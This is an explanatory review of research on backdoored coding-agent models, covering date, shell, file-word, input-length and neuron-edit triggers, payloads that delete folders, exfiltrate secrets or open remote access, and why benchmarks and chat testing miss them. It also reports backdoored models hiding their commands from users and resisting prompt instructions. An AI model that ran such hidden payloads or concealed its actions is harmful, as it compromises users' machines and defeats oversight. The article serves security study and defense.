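Once the trigger year arrives, the agent makes an upload on nearly every request, so the backdoor stays hidden only from users who read the agent's closing message and not its commands. At temperature zero, none of the six *SilentCall* models mentioned the upload in a reply. When Pallakonda and colleagues put the same call and its result into the original model's context, that model mentioned the upload in over 90% of its replies. In 95% to 97% of triggered cases, the backdoored models made the upload call alongside the one the user wanted, so the task still went ahead.

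Reinforcement learning added little to this silence, although *Sleeper Cell* presented it as the step that teaches the silence. After fine-tuning alone, the 4-billion-weight model mentioned the upload in 0.23% of replies, and reinforcement learning lowered this only to 0.16%. *SilentCall* offers the simpler explanation that the closing reply in each poisoned example came unchanged from the clean conversation, so the model had never trained on a reply that mentioned an upload. The *SilentCall* count could have missed replies that described the upload in other words, because it searched for a distinctive piece of the payload's text.

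The team also trained 161 versions of the smaller model to see how many poisoned examples the attack needs. No version with fewer than 750 reached a 90% success rate, even when poisoned examples made up almost half the data. Adding clean data therefore didn't weaken the attack, but it kept the backdoor hidden. Of the 36 successful versions with at least as many clean examples as poisoned ones, 31 had a false-trigger rate of 2% or less, compared with only 7 of the 27 that had more poisoned examples than clean ones.

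Near the threshold, the outcome depended largely on chance. Four runs on identical data finished with almost the same training loss, a measure of how well a model fits its examples, yet their success rates ranged from 23% to 99.7%. A developer who trained on such data by accident would see nothing unusual in the training record. The threshold is well above the 100 traces that were enough for Boisvert and colleagues, but the two studies differ in model, trigger and payload, so the gap can't be attributed to any one of these.

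Both papers describe a backdoor that switches on when the date reaches the chosen year. But every triggered test used that year, so neither paper shows whether the uploads would continue the following year. The conversations were synthetic and short, and the team did not run the models in a commercial coding harness.

### Did benchmarks reveal the damage?

Accounts of this work disagree on whether the backdoor lowered scores on standard benchmarks, and *Sleeper Cell* contains support for both views. Its abstract describes state-of-the-art performance on benign tasks, but its table shows that the score fell from 0.81 to 0.57 on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. Scores also fell from 0.79 to 0.66 on HellaSwag, which tests the choice of a sensible continuation for a passage, and from 0.81 to 0.75 on MMLU, a general-knowledge test. Scores on four other benchmarks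 fell by 0.04 or less.

Pallakonda and colleagues suggested that the TruthfulQA drop came from training the model to deceive, and that defenders could treat such drops as a sign of tampering. But they didn't fine-tune a model on the clean conversations alone, so they couldn't separate the effect of the poison from that of fine-tuning. *SilentCall* includes that comparison.

| Score (%) | Original model | Fine-tuned on clean data only | Fine-tuned on clean and poisoned data |
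|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion weights, average of 18 benchmarks | 52.1 | 44.9 | 45.5 |
| 4 billion weights, TruthfulQA | 57.0 | 52.0 | 48.5 |
| 4 billion weights, HellaSwag | 65.6 | 67.3 | 56.6 |
| 8 billion weights, average of 18 benchmarks | 55.5 | 56.0 | 55.4 |
| 8 billion weights, TruthfulQA | 67.0 | 55.3 | 55.6 |
| 8 billion weights, HellaSwag | 74.3 | 74.2 | 69.5 |

Fine-tuning caused most of the drop in scores. The smaller model lost about seven points on average and the larger one almost none, whether or not the training data contained poison. The larger model's TruthfulQA score fell by nearly 12 points after clean fine-tuning too, so that drop is not a sign of a backdoor.

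HellaSwag is an exception, with the poisoned models scoring about 11 and 5 points below their clean counterparts. Pallakonda and colleagues left it out when they assessed whether benchmarks can detect poisoned models, considering only four safety and factuality tests. The poison may have caused the gap, but the poisoned models also trained on twice as many conversations. Single runs also vary a great deal. On one coding benchmark, the smaller clean model scored 11, while the original scored 34 and the poisoned one scored 30.

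In *Sleeper Cell*, accuracy on terminal requests rose from 45% to 88%. A user with no clean version of the model for comparison would mostly see an improvement, as with the customer-service agent that Boisvert and colleagues poisoned.

### A shell as the trigger

Haryati and Zychlinski, of the software-security company JFrog, built a model with a backdoor that activates when a shell is present. Unlike a plain chat program, a harness describes its tools to the model, so the context contains evidence of a shell before the user types anything.

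Haryati and Zychlinski trained an adapter for an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, which took about three hours on one Apple M2 Max chip. In the poisoned examples, a shell was available, and the model began its first turn with one fixed command before answering normally. In examples that had no shell or started partway through a conversation, the model answered normally, without the command. The researchers varied the subject, the assistant's persona and the wording of the instructions so that only the shell and the first turn reliably predicted the command.

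The command read a secret from the environment variables and sent it to the attacker. In one test, when the user asked for the capital of France, the model issued the command and then gave a short paragraph about Paris. It did not issue the command again when the user asked further questions. A locked-down sandbox did not fully contain the leak.

The main test covered five ways of writing tool calls under nine conditions, including a missing secret, no network and no shell. The model behaved as its makers intended in all 45 cases, including the five with no shell, where the backdoor stayed inactive. The original model, without the adapter, never attempted the command in 24 comparison runs.

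Haryati and Zychlinski also tried to stop the behaviour with instructions. They wrote four sets of standing instructions against it, one of which declared all startup routines disabled and told the model never to run commands before answering. They tried each set with the five tool-call formats, and the model issued its command in all 20 trials. An instruction only adds to the model's context, and training had made the command likely under many different instructions. The test is small, with only four wordings, and its results would be consistent with a true rate of about 86%, but it shows that instructions in the prompt do not reliably prevent the behaviour. When they asked the model afterwards which commands it had run, it did not disclose the command in any of 10 trials.

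In a further 30 tests, which removed or reworded the usual description of the tools, the trigger did not always work. The model acted every time the harness declared the shell through the standard tool interface, even without standing instructions. When the harness relied on a written description of the tools, the model acted only if the description matched the format in use, which happened once in 25 tests. With a tool-call format absent from its training, it acted in two of nine cases.

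### Why a chat window misses it

People often test a downloaded model by chatting with it, but this would not reveal the JFrog model's backdoor, which needs a shell in the context. Asking harder questions or asking the model to misbehave would not help, because the software around the conversation has to provide the shell.

A tester would catch the backdoor by giving the model a shell and reading its first command, but not by scoring only the finished work. Haryati and Zychlinski gave the backdoored model and the original six small coding tasks with a shell available, and checked the resulting programs automatically. The backdoored model issued its extra command at the start of every task and passed all six, while the original passed five.

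The *SilentCall* backdoor requires a different test. A tester could give that model a shell and read every command for a month without finding more than a rare false trigger, as long as the date in the context fell before the year that activates the backdoor. Setting the date forward would expose it, but would not expose the JFrog model tested in a chat window.

### Cues in sequence and the length of the input

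Qiu, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Trigger*, made a backdoor that needs several cues in a set order. Once triggered, it made agents on a simulated shopping site buy the most expensive item, whatever the user wanted. The first cue was a rare string in the user's request, so someone had to put it there. The next two were pieces of text from pages that the agent reached by following the attack so far. The agent learned to go back a step if a cue was missing or out of order.

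Across four text models, the model took the attacker's action in an average of 97% to 100% of triggered test cases. Incomplete sequences set off the attack in at most 4% of cases, and usually in none, so a tester who found one cue by chance would learn almost nothing from it. The method might carry over to a terminal, where each command's output could supply the next cue, but Qiu and colleagues did not test that.

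They also report that the backdoor made agents better at their ordinary work, most clearly in one model that had already trained on the shopping site. Its score rose from 0.38 to 0.56 with clean data and to 0.68 with the backdoor. But two general-purpose models did worse with the backdoor than with clean data alone, and one of them scored 0.10 instead of 0.18. Part of the gain probably came from training on how to recover from an unexpected page, which the poisoned data included and the clean data did not.

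*MetaBackdoor* (Wen, Russinovich and colleagues, 2026) used the length of the input as a trigger, rather than any particular wording. Language models receive information about each token's position so that they can tell what order the tokens are in, and a model can therefore learn to behave differently once its input passes a certain length. To check that position was the cue, Wen and colleagues kept the text of short inputs the same and widened the spacing between the position numbers. The model gave the attacker's answer 24% of the time at normal spacing, 82% at double spacing and 100% at triple. The 24% doesn't indicate that the backdoor was firing on short inputs, because the attacker's answer was one of four news topics and was often correct.

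An agent's context grows with every command, so a long enough session would cross a length threshold without anyone supplying a cue. Wen and colleagues describe a version in which a model emails the whole conversation to the attacker once it grows long enough, but they call this a proof of concept. Their main tests, with success rates above 96%, involved classifying short texts. The spacing experiment used a threshold of only 90 tokens, which a coding harness's standing instructions would exceed before the user's first request. These tests don't show whether a model could detect a threshold tens of thousands of tokens into a session.

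### Conditions that testers hold constant

Dates, tools and session lengths are normal features of deployment, and testers have little reason to vary them. Most tests use the computer's current date and whichever tools the test needs, and they keep sessions short because long ones cost more. Holding these conditions constant is also good experimental practice because it makes scores comparable. A larger benchmark varies the questions but not the date, tools or session length that could trigger a backdoor.

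Haryati and Zychlinski made a similar mistake with their own attack, overlooking a condition that its trigger depended on. An early version of their automatic check passed a model whose backdoor worked only with certain wordings of the tool description, because every prompt in the check used those wordings.

The number of tests grows quickly when every condition is varied. Testing ten possible years, with and without a shell, in short and long sessions, takes 40 versions of every task, and triggers that fire only some of the time require repeated runs of each version. Pallakonda and colleagues point out that an attacker could also use a region, an account or a topic as a trigger.

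These broad triggers also make the attack easier to detect. A date sets off every copy of the model in use, and a shell sets off every copy in a coding harness, so many more people have a chance to notice the payload. A company's name in a file path, or a cue specific to one coding tool, would limit the attack to fewer targets and be harder for a tester to guess. A tester who thinks of the date can test for it by changing one line of the context.

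## Kerkoporta: coding agents that act on a word in a file

A rare-string trigger gives the attacker finer control than a date or a shell tool, if the string reaches the agent. Syros and colleagues put such backdoors in coding agents and placed the trigger in the name or contents of a file that the agent comes across during a harmless task. They called the attack Kerkoporta, after a gate in the walls of Constantinople. The historian Doukas wrote that Ottoman troops entered the city through this open gate in 1453.

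The attacker in Kerkoporta fine-tunes an open model and publishes it with an attractive claim about its abilities, but can't control who runs it or how. The attacker knows a good deal about the harnesses, because anyone can connect Claude Code or Codex to a model on their own computer and read everything the harness sends to it. Even a proprietary harness's instructions and tool formats are therefore not secret.

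In the paper's example, a user asks the agent to find leftover to-do notes in a project. The agent searches, and the results contain the trigger. In its next turn, the model requests the payload along with the harmless work. The harness runs both, and the agent's final message mentions only the notes. None of the three early studies of backdoored agents tested a trigger in material returned to the agent together with a payload in the shell.

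The attack also requires someone to put the trigger word in a file. In the experiments, the researchers inserted it themselves just before each run. An attacker with no access to the victim's computer would need another route, perhaps a contribution to a public project that the victim later opens. The study's success rates apply only once the word is in the file.

### Planting the rule, then restoring the skill

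Syros and colleagues attacked two Qwen3.5 models, with 4 and 9 billion weights, because people can run models of that size on ordinary hardware and have a reason to download them. To make training data, they had a much larger Qwen3.5 model solve about 2,400 coding tasks in Claude Code and kept the traces. They then edited some of the traces so that a tool result contained the trigger and the agent's next action included the payload.

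The attack was tested with three payloads. The first deletes the agent's working folder, which also ends the task because its files are gone. The second installs a lasting hook that reports every later command to the attacker, and the third opens a connection through which the attacker can control the computer. With the last two, the agent still finishes its work, so the user has less reason to check what it did.

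A model trained only on poisoned traces might learn to issue the payload after any similar tool result, with or without the trigger, because the payload follows a tool result in every poisoned trace. To prevent this, Syros and colleagues paired each poisoned trace with a clean twin that had the same task and the same tool result but no trigger, and in which the agent carried on with the task. Only a rule that depends on the trigger fits both traces. Pallakonda and colleagues used the same idea when they made pairs of conversations that differed in their date. The explanation is plausible, but Syros and colleagues report no model trained without the twins, so it is unknown how much the twins helped.

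Supervised training planted the rule but also made the models worse at coding. The second stage, reinforcement learning on ordinary programming tasks, was meant to restore that skill without removing the backdoor.

### Familiar tasks and unfamiliar projects

The researchers measured success on familiar and unfamiliar tasks. The familiar tasks came from the same collection as the training tasks but were not used in training. The unfamiliar tasks used five public GitHub projects. For one project, the agent had to list every file and explain the main ones. For another, it had to read the introduction and the main source file and summarize the project in two sentences. The trigger was a file name in two projects and part of a file's contents in the other three. The researchers ran the agent on each project 20 times with the trigger and 20 times without it.

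A run counted as a success only if the payload executed and had its intended effect. Runs in which the agent never came across the trigger were excluded.

| Model and payload | Familiar tasks, 25% poison | Familiar tasks, 50% poison | Unfamiliar projects, 25% poison | Unfamiliar projects, 50% poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion weights, deletes the folder | 95% | 95% | 63% | 84% |
| 4 billion weights, reports commands | 92% | 86% | 33% | 95% |
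| 4 billion weights, opens remote access | 86% | 94% | 44% | 90% |
| 9 billion weights, deletes the folder | 100% | 100% | 49% | 94% |
| 9 billion weights, reports commands | 95% | 94% | 58% | 84% |
| 9 billion weights, opens remote access | 97% | 95% | 58% | 89% |

The lower poison rate was enough on familiar tasks, but at that rate the attack worked in only a third to two thirds of the runs on unfamiliar projects. A researcher who tested only familiar tasks would have concluded that more poison was pointless and badly overestimated the attack. Most of the earlier studies tested their backdoors on tasks much like the training data, so their high success rates may not hold on unfamiliar tasks either.

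The poison rates here are fractions of the clean traces, so once the twins are added, poisoned traces make up a sixth of the training mixture at the 25% rate and a quarter at the 50% rate. If the 2,400 solved tasks are the clean base, that means roughly 600 and 1,200 poisoned traces, compared with the 100 that were enough for Boisvert and colleagues' customer-service agent. Part of the difference may come from the trigger, since Boisvert and colleagues also found that meaningless identifiers took far more poison to learn than fluent text. These amounts are realistic for an attacker who runs the whole training, but not for an outsider who slips a few traces into someone else's collection.

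Results varied widely between projects. At the 25% rate, the smaller model never issued any of the three payloads in cli-spinners, a collection of loading animations, but issued them in 90% to 95% of runs in typer, a tool for building command-line programs. The position of the trigger doesn't explain these differences. In both cli-spinners and isarray, the agent encountered the trigger while reading a file, but the smaller model deleted the folder in none of the cli-spinners runs and all of the isarray runs. Even at the 50% rate, the larger model installed the reporting hook in only 37% of runs on one project. Five projects are too few to show what causes the variation, and another five could have given very different averages.

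The success rates are also somewhat higher because they exclude runs in which the agent never encountered the trigger. For the smaller model with the reporting payload at the 50% rate, the agent encountered the trigger in 90 of 100 runs and the attack worked in 85. The table lists 95%, the success rate among runs where the agent encountered the trigger, averaged over the projects. An attacker who had planted the word in all 100 runs would have succeeded in 85% of them.

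When a model issued a payload, the command was almost always correct. The exception was the smaller model with the reporting hook at the lower poison rate, which attempted the payload in 41% of triggered runs and succeeded in 33%.

False triggers were rare. Eleven of the twelve combinations of model, payload and poison rate each produced no payload in 100 runs without the trigger, though the true rate could still be as high as about 3%. The exception was the larger model with the remote-access payload at the 50% poison rate, which opened a connection in 5 of 20 clean runs on one project and in none on the other four. This suggests that something in that project resembled the learned cue, although the paper doesn't identify it. One user with a project like that could expose the backdoor within a day.

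### What the benchmarks recorded

People who download a coding model are likely to judge it by its benchmark scores, so Syros and colleagues ran the models on two benchmarks before and after the attack. TerminalBench-Lite tests agents on tasks in a terminal. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 real problem reports from Python projects, and the agent must resolve each one so that the project's tests pass. The table shows the average score on each benchmark and the attack success rate on unfamiliar projects for the reporting payload at the 50% poison rate.

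| Model and stage | TerminalBench-Lite | SWE-bench Verified | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion weights, original | 31.0 | 42.9 | |
| 4 billion weights, after supervised training | 24.1 | 38.1 | 94.8% |
| 4 billion weights, after reinforcement learning | 35.6 | 40.9 | 96.2% |
| 9 billion weights, original | 40.9 | 54.3 | |
| 9 billion weights, after supervised training | 35.8 | 47.4 | 84.1% |
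| 9 billion weights, after reinforcement learning | 36.5 | 47.3 | 83.8% |

Supervised training lowered each model's score by 5 to 7 points on each benchmark, but the poison may not be the cause. Syros and colleagues cite work in which fine-tuning small coding models on clean data lowered their scores by about 5 points, and they did not report results for their own models trained only on clean traces. *SilentCall* did include that comparison, and found that fine-tuning accounted for most of the drop in its smaller model's scores.

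The paper concludes that reinforcement learning recovered most or all of the loss. That is fair for the smaller model, which ended above the original on TerminalBench-Lite and 2 points below it on SWE-bench Verified. The larger model gained less than a point on one benchmark and nothing on the other. The claim that it recovered depends on scores that exclude runs over the time limit. With those runs excluded, the larger model reached 57.8 on TerminalBench-Lite, against 51.3 for the original, and 57.9 on SWE-bench Verified, against 59.2.

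Leaving out runs that time out favours the slower model. Hard tasks are the most likely to time out, so a model that times out more often has more of its failures removed from the average. The poisoned models were slower. After supervised training, the larger model timed out on 92 SWE-bench tasks, up from 46, probably because it had picked up the teacher's habit of reasoning at length. A user would notice that this model takes longer and fails more often. Only the smaller model's results support the paper's warning that victims may prefer the compromised version, and its gain came from extra training that an honest developer could also have given a clean model.

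The attack success rate barely changed during reinforcement learning, as in Boisvert and colleagues' test, probably because the practice tasks again contained no trigger. A buyer of a suspect model therefore can't count on further training in ordinary coding to remove a backdoor. However, these runs were short and the attacker designed them. The paper doesn't test whether the backdoor would survive longer training by someone else.

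### A backdoor that announces itself

Many recent models write out reasoning before they act. The harness treats that text as working notes, separate from the tool call and the message to the user. In the poisoned traces, the notes openly recorded that the model had seen the trigger and would issue the payload, and afterwards that it had done so and would return to the task.

Those statements could expose the attack, so Syros and colleagues tested whether the backdoor needed them. They removed the statements from the poisoned traces, kept the poison rate at 50%, and trained both models again with the reporting payload. On unfamiliar projects, the attack success rate fell from 95% to 1% for the smaller model and from 84% to zero for the larger one. On familiar tasks, it fell from 86% to 2% for the smaller model but only from 94% to 61% for the larger one.

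One likely explanation is that the statement breaks a hard step into two easier ones. Without it, the model must go directly from a strange word somewhere in a long file listing to a particular command. With it, the model first writes that the word is present, and the command then follows from that sentence, which sits immediately before it in the context. Recognizing a word should carry over to a new project more easily than a link between a whole situation and a command. The larger model's 61% fits this account, since that model had evidently learned to connect the payload with the look of the training tasks, which was useless elsewhere.

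Earlier results limit how widely this finding applies. The BadAgent models also wrote that they had detected the trigger, and nobody tested them without that statement. But Pallakonda and colleagues rewarded a 4-billion-weight model for avoiding giveaway words in its reasoning, and it still issued its hidden upload in nearly every triggered test. Their test conversations were short, all of one type, and similar to the training data. The ablation shows only that a backdoor in a small model, with the trigger buried in a long coding task, didn't carry over to new projects unless the model had learned to mention the trigger.

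The model mentions the trigger in its reasoning before it produces the tool call, and the harness runs nothing until then. A defender's program could therefore read the reasoning as it appears and stop the agent before the command runs. When the wording is this blunt, even a simple search for mentions of triggers would probably catch it. Anyone who runs an open model on their own computer can see all of its reasoning.

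Syros and colleagues didn't run such a monitor, so how often it would catch these models, or stop clean ones by mistake, is unmeasured. They also compared only full acknowledgement with none, so it is unclear whether the model needs an honest statement or just some written step that leads to the command, such as an invented maintenance reason. Researchers had already weakened this hope by training models to produce an attacker's chosen output while the written reasoning looks harmless.

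### From Claude Code to Pi and Codex

The LangChain and BadAgent models wrote commands in one program's format. Current harnesses use structured tool calls that work in similar ways, which makes it easy to swap one model for another and might also let a backdoor move between harnesses.

Syros and colleagues took models poisoned with Claude Code traces at the 50% rate and ran them, without adaptation, in two harnesses that had not been used in the poisoning.

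| Model | Claude Code | Pi | Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion weights | 97% | 74% | 37% |
| 9 billion weights | 91% | 77% | 63% |

Pi is an open-source coding harness whose shell tool closely resembles Claude Code's. Codex's shell tool has a different name and takes the command in two parts, so the model has to express the same action in an unfamiliar form. Syros and colleagues think this explains the larger drop in Codex. Their explanation fits the numbers, but the harnesses also differ in their standing instructions and other tools, and the experiment changed all of these at once. When the payload appeared, it was nearly always accurate, and no harness had any false triggers.

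Results again vary widely around the averages. In Codex, the larger model issued the payload in every triggered run on typer and in none on cli-spinners. The smaller model issued it in 90% of triggered runs on isarray and 7% on typer. For the two payloads that let the task continue, the Claude Code figures are also 2 to 7 points higher than in the main results. A difference of a few points between harnesses would therefore mean little, but the gap between Claude Code and Codex is much larger.

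A 37% success rate is still useful to an attacker who can't choose the victim's harness, because the agent may encounter the trigger in many sessions and a single success installs the hook or opens the connection. An unusual harness lowers the odds of each attempt but doesn't remove the backdoor, so defenders can't rely on it for protection.

Some attackers would prefer a backdoor that works in fewer harnesses. In their last experiment, Syros and colleagues made the backdoor require both the trigger in a file and a particular tool in the list that the harness offers the model. They chose a tool that only Claude Code has. Training now needed more kinds of clean example, including the trigger without the tool and the tool without the trigger, so that neither alone would activate the backdoor.

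When Claude Code offered the tool, the larger model issued the payload in 95% of triggered runs and the smaller one in 63%. Both rates fell to zero when the researchers removed only that tool and left the trigger in place, and both were also zero in Pi. Making the backdoor depend on the tool also made it less precise. The smaller model's success rate fell by about a third from its earlier level, and the larger model issued the payload without the trigger in 5% of runs with the tool, 1% without the tool and 2% in Pi.

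Someone screening a model before use could know the exact trigger word and still see nothing if the test ran in the wrong harness, or in the right one with a shortened list of tools. Testers commonly shorten the list because long tool descriptions make tests slower and more expensive. Syros and colleagues cut the roughly 40 tools in the full version of Claude Code to a small set. They also ran both benchmarks in a simpler harness called Terminus 2, where a backdoor tied to a Claude Code tool could not have activated. Tests therefore need to use the same harness and tools as the people who will work with the model.

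### A cheaper demonstration in Codex

Syros and colleagues argue that coding agents are harder to backdoor than chat models. Their attack needed a large teacher model, hundreds of edited traces, clean counterparts and a second stage of training on several data-centre graphics cards. A security company produced a working attack with far fewer resources, but under easier conditions.

ProjectDiscovery's *How abliterated models can get you pwned* (Prince Chaddha, 6 October 2026) describes a backdoored model with 7 billion weights that the company ran in Codex. When a chosen phrase appeared, the model stole a project's credentials. Abliteration is an edit that takes little compute and removes a model's ability to refuse requests by finding the direction in its weights that carries refusal and subtracting it. Abliterated versions of most popular open models are available on Hugging Face. ProjectDiscovery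 singles them out because they are the most common reason people download altered weights without checking them. Abliteration doesn't itself plant a backdoor, but a person looking for such a model has already accepted a stranger's changes, and an additional one would be hard to spot.

Caimito Agile Life's *A Useful AI Model Can Still Carry a Backdoor* (2026), a commentary by Stephan Schwab, reports that the company started with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and used 125 poisoned examples and less than $50 of computing. The payload fetched and ran a script that looked for settings files and private keys. The model produced this payload for all 50 test prompts with the trigger and the expected tool call for all 50 without it. A complete run through Codex then sent dummy credentials to the company's server.

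ProjectDiscovery's attack succeeded in all 50 trials, compared with the 37% and 63% that Syros and colleagues measured in Codex, but the tests have little in common. ProjectDiscovery checked the tool call that followed each prompt. In the Codex tests, the agent had to find the trigger while exploring an unfamiliar project, and its model had been poisoned in a different harness. Fifty clean prompts are also too few to rule out a false-trigger rate of 5%. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct is an older model that answers without a separate stage of reasoning, so a monitor that reads reasoning would have had none to check.

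Caimito Agile Life notes that the experiment used a deliberately altered model, so it isn't evidence against the one Codex uses by default. It also notes that the experiment doesn't establish which of Codex's permission settings would have blocked the theft, which depended on an environment that allowed both the command and the outgoing transfer. The attack's low price still matters. Chaos Labs' *We Backdoored an Open Model in One Day* describes a similar exercise with an even smaller model, of 0.6 billion weights, in an unchanged copy of Pi. An attacker satisfied with a trigger phrase in the prompt and short tasks needs little money or time. The expensive parts of Kerkoporta make the backdoor reliable on new projects and preserve the model's ordinary skill.

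*Trained to betray*, a post by Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues on Microsoft's security blog (12 November 2026), treats poisoned datasets alongside poisoned checkpoints as ways to make a coding agent run an attacker's code. Three of its contributors, Amanda Minnich, Blake Bullwinkel and Giorgio Severi, also worked on Kerkoporta. An attacker who poisons a dataset would be in a weaker position than the one Syros and colleagues tested, because a developer might dilute the poisoned traces with clean ones. The fall in success between the 50% and 25% poison rates suggests that dilution could weaken this type of attack, at least on unfamiliar projects.

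An attacker can also create a backdoor without tampering with the training data. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) reports that editing fewer than ten neurons, the computing units of a network, could turn a capable agent model into a sleeper agent.

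## Lazarus: a backdoor made by editing a few neurons

*Lazare, veni foras* (Zeng, Severi and colleagues, 2026) shows that someone who changes only a few neurons in the last layer of a finished model can make it write a chosen command when a chosen cue appears. Microsoft calls this edit Lazarus. It requires a copy of the weights and permission to save a changed version, whereas Kerkoporta took two stages of training.

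### Who could make the edit

The attacker is anyone who can alter a checkpoint before it goes into use, such as a stranger who republishes an open model or an employee with access to a company's model store. Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (2026) reports Microsoft's warning that an outsider could gain the same access through a compromised account, development pipeline or storage system. A company that uses only models it trained itself is therefore exposed too.

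The attacker doesn't have to poison the training data or retrain the model, but does need examples. Zeng and colleagues ran each target model on ordinary tasks, kept the traces, and fitted the new neuron weights to them. According to a Russian-language news report, *Microsoft научилась прятать бэкдор в 10 нейронах* (2026), the attack takes no more computing power than running the model normally.

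None of the experiments fine-tuned an edited model afterwards, so it is unknown how well the edit would hold up if the victim did.

### What a neuron does

A language model passes its context through a stack of layers. For each position in the text, it keeps a vector, a list of several thousand numbers, and each layer adds to it. After the last layer, the model compares the vector with a stored vector for each token in its vocabulary. The better the match, the more likely the model is to produce that token next.

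Part of each layer is a feed-forward block, a bank of neurons that work side by side. In many current models these neurons are gated, which means that each has three sets of weights: a gate $w_n^g$, an "up" vector $w_n^u$ and a "down" vector $w_n^d$. If $h$ is the vector that reaches the block, the activation of neuron $n$ is

$$a_n(h) = \mathrm{silu}\big(\langle w_n^g, h\rangle\big)\,\langle w_n^u, h\rangle, \qquad \mathrm{silu}(z) = \frac{z}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

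The angle brackets mean multiplying the matching entries and adding up the results, which gives a single number. The silu function leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and maps large negative ones close to zero. The neuron then adds $a_n(h)\,w_n^d$ to the running vector.

If the up weights give 2 and the gate weights give 6, the activation is about 12, and the neuron adds about twelve times its down vector. If the gate weights give −6 instead, the activation is about −0.03, and the neuron adds almost nothing. The gate and up weights thus determine which contexts the neuron responds to and how strongly. The down weights determine what it adds, which is always a multiple of the same vector.

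Many neurons contribute very little. Zeng and colleagues call a set of neurons dormant if silencing it hardly changes the model's predictions on ordinary text. They measure the change with the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_t p(t)\,\ln\frac{p(t)}{q(t)},$$

where $p(t)$ is the probability that the original model gives to token $t$, and $q(t)$ is the probability after the change. The divergence is zero when the two agree on every token. The researchers silenced 128 neurons at once in the last feed-forward block of two models, and the average divergence stayed below 0.001. One of the two, Nemotron-Terminal-8B, is a model with 8 billion weights that NVIDIA built for terminal work, and it has more than 12,000 neurons in that block. An attacker can overwrite a few dormant ones without removing anything that users would miss.

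A neuron is dormant only relative to the text used to measure it. One that does nothing on coding tasks and mathematics questions might still matter for other kinds of text.

### One neuron for each token

An attacker can store a small piece of a backdoor in one neuron by setting its gate to open when the trigger is in the context and its down vector to favour one particular token. If the effect is strong enough, that token scores higher than every other candidate. "One reprogrammed neuron can inject one token," Dimitris Papailiopoulos, one of the Microsoft researchers, told TechRadar in *'Model weights need the same level of scrutiny as code'*.

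The model writes a command one token at a time. Each new token joins the context, so the vector $h$ is different at the next position. A second neuron can therefore respond to the trigger followed by the command's first token, and push the output toward the second. A third responds once two tokens are in place, and so on. Because each neuron's push has a fixed direction, a command of seven tokens takes about seven neurons. It might take fewer if some positions could share a push, and Zeng and colleagues' proof that it can't relies on a strong extra assumption.

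The amount of editing needed depends on the length of the command, but even a short command can be powerful. If the machine can reach the attacker's server, the command can download a script of any length and run it with whatever access the harness gives to the agent's commands. The attacker can also change the script after the victim has installed the model, so they don't have to settle on one kind of damage when they make the edit.

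### The theorem and its conditions

Zeng and colleagues prove that this construction works under certain conditions. For a command of $P$ tokens, two conditions ensure that $P$ edited neurons are enough to make the model write it:

- The vectors $h$ at the $P$ positions must be linearly independent, meaning that none of them is a weighted sum of the others.
- Each token of the command must be reachable, so that some final vector would make it the model's first choice.

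To guarantee that the model also stays normal elsewhere, the theorem needs separability. For every position in the command, a flat boundary must divide the vector there from the vectors of all the ordinary contexts considered and of the command's other positions, with some room to spare. If the overwritten neurons were dormant to within a divergence of $\kappa$, then

$$\text{average shift in ordinary predictions} \;\le\; \sqrt{\kappa/2} + \varepsilon,$$

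where $\varepsilon$ can be as small as the attacker wants. The shift is half the sum of the absolute changes in the next-token probabilities. With $\kappa = 0.001$, the bound is about 0.022, so on average the edit moves at most about 2% of the probability from some tokens to others.

The argument depends on whether real models satisfy separability. As evidence that they do, the researchers trained simple linear classifiers on the vectors that reach the last block, and these distinguished triggered from untriggered contexts with more than 96% accuracy in all three models they studied. The paper acknowledges that this falls short of the theorem's condition, which allows no exceptions among ordinary contexts and requires a separate boundary for each position in the command.

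In a second test, the researchers cut each trace off before the trigger appeared. The classifiers still did better than chance, so some of the signal comes from the kind of task and not from the trigger. An edited neuron could likewise respond partly to the kind of task. Syros and colleagues tried to prevent this by pairing each poisoned trace with a matching clean one. Zeng and colleagues used untriggered traces as a contrast but did not match them to the poisoned ones.

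The guarantee also covers only the ordinary contexts used in the calculation. It assumes that the model always picks its most likely token and that the block's output is added directly to the running vector. Google's Gemma, one of the three models, rescales that output first, so the evidence for Gemma comes only from experiments.

### Success on recorded traces

The experiments used two kinds of trigger. One was a fixed phrase that the researchers added to the request. The other was an ordinary word that already appeared in about half of the agent's traces, either in a tool's output or in the agent's own text. Microsoft's public example is a model whose backdoor activates in 2027, but none of the success-rate tests used a date as the trigger.

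The main success rate is measured on recorded traces from the unedited model. A tester cuts each trace where the payload should begin and gives the edited model the correct earlier tokens at each position. The trace counts as a success only if the model's most likely token is correct at every position in the payload. A model that passes would also have written the command unaided from that point if it always chose its most likely token. Deployed models usually choose with some randomness, and the test doesn't run any commands. The payload was a short, harmless command that prints a marker, without the surrounding syntax that a harness usually needs before it will run anything.

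Editing seven neurons was enough to backdoor Nemotron. The edits were fitted on 23 examples, 7 with the trigger and 16 without. The edited model produced the payload in at least 98.8% of triggered traces for both kinds of trigger, and never in the more than 2,100 untriggered traces for each kind. Beyond these 23 examples, the researchers also used 1,608 untriggered examples to decide which neurons to edit and a full validation set to choose the final settings. More fitting data hardly changed the success rate, but it brought the model's ordinary predictions closer to the original's.

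Qwen3.6-27B, a general model with 27 billion weights, was harder to backdoor. With the ordinary-word trigger and 1% of the fitting data, about two dozen examples, the attack succeeded in 51.0% of triggered traces. With all of the roughly 2,400 examples, the success rate reached 83.7%.

The abstract says Qwen and Gemma (31 billion weights) are "equally vulnerable". The table compares validation traces, which come from the same pool of tasks as the fitting data, with traces from new tasks. Both columns use the full fitting data, and each cell gives the success rate for the ordinary word, then for the added phrase.

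| Model | Validation traces | Traces from new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-Terminal-8B | 99.8%, 100% | 100%, 100% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 98.2%, 98.9% | 84.8%, 82.1% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 100%, 98.7% | |

The three models scored similarly on validation traces, but on new tasks Qwen lost about 15 points and Nemotron lost nothing. Nemotron's traces all came from one harness, whereas Qwen's final test included a harness that was absent from the fitting data, so the difference may reflect the variety of the test as much as the models. Gemma went through the same varied procedure as Qwen, so its validation scores of 98.7% and 100% probably overstate its performance on new tasks. Kerkoporta's success rates similarly fell from familiar tasks to unfamiliar projects, at least at the lower poison rate.

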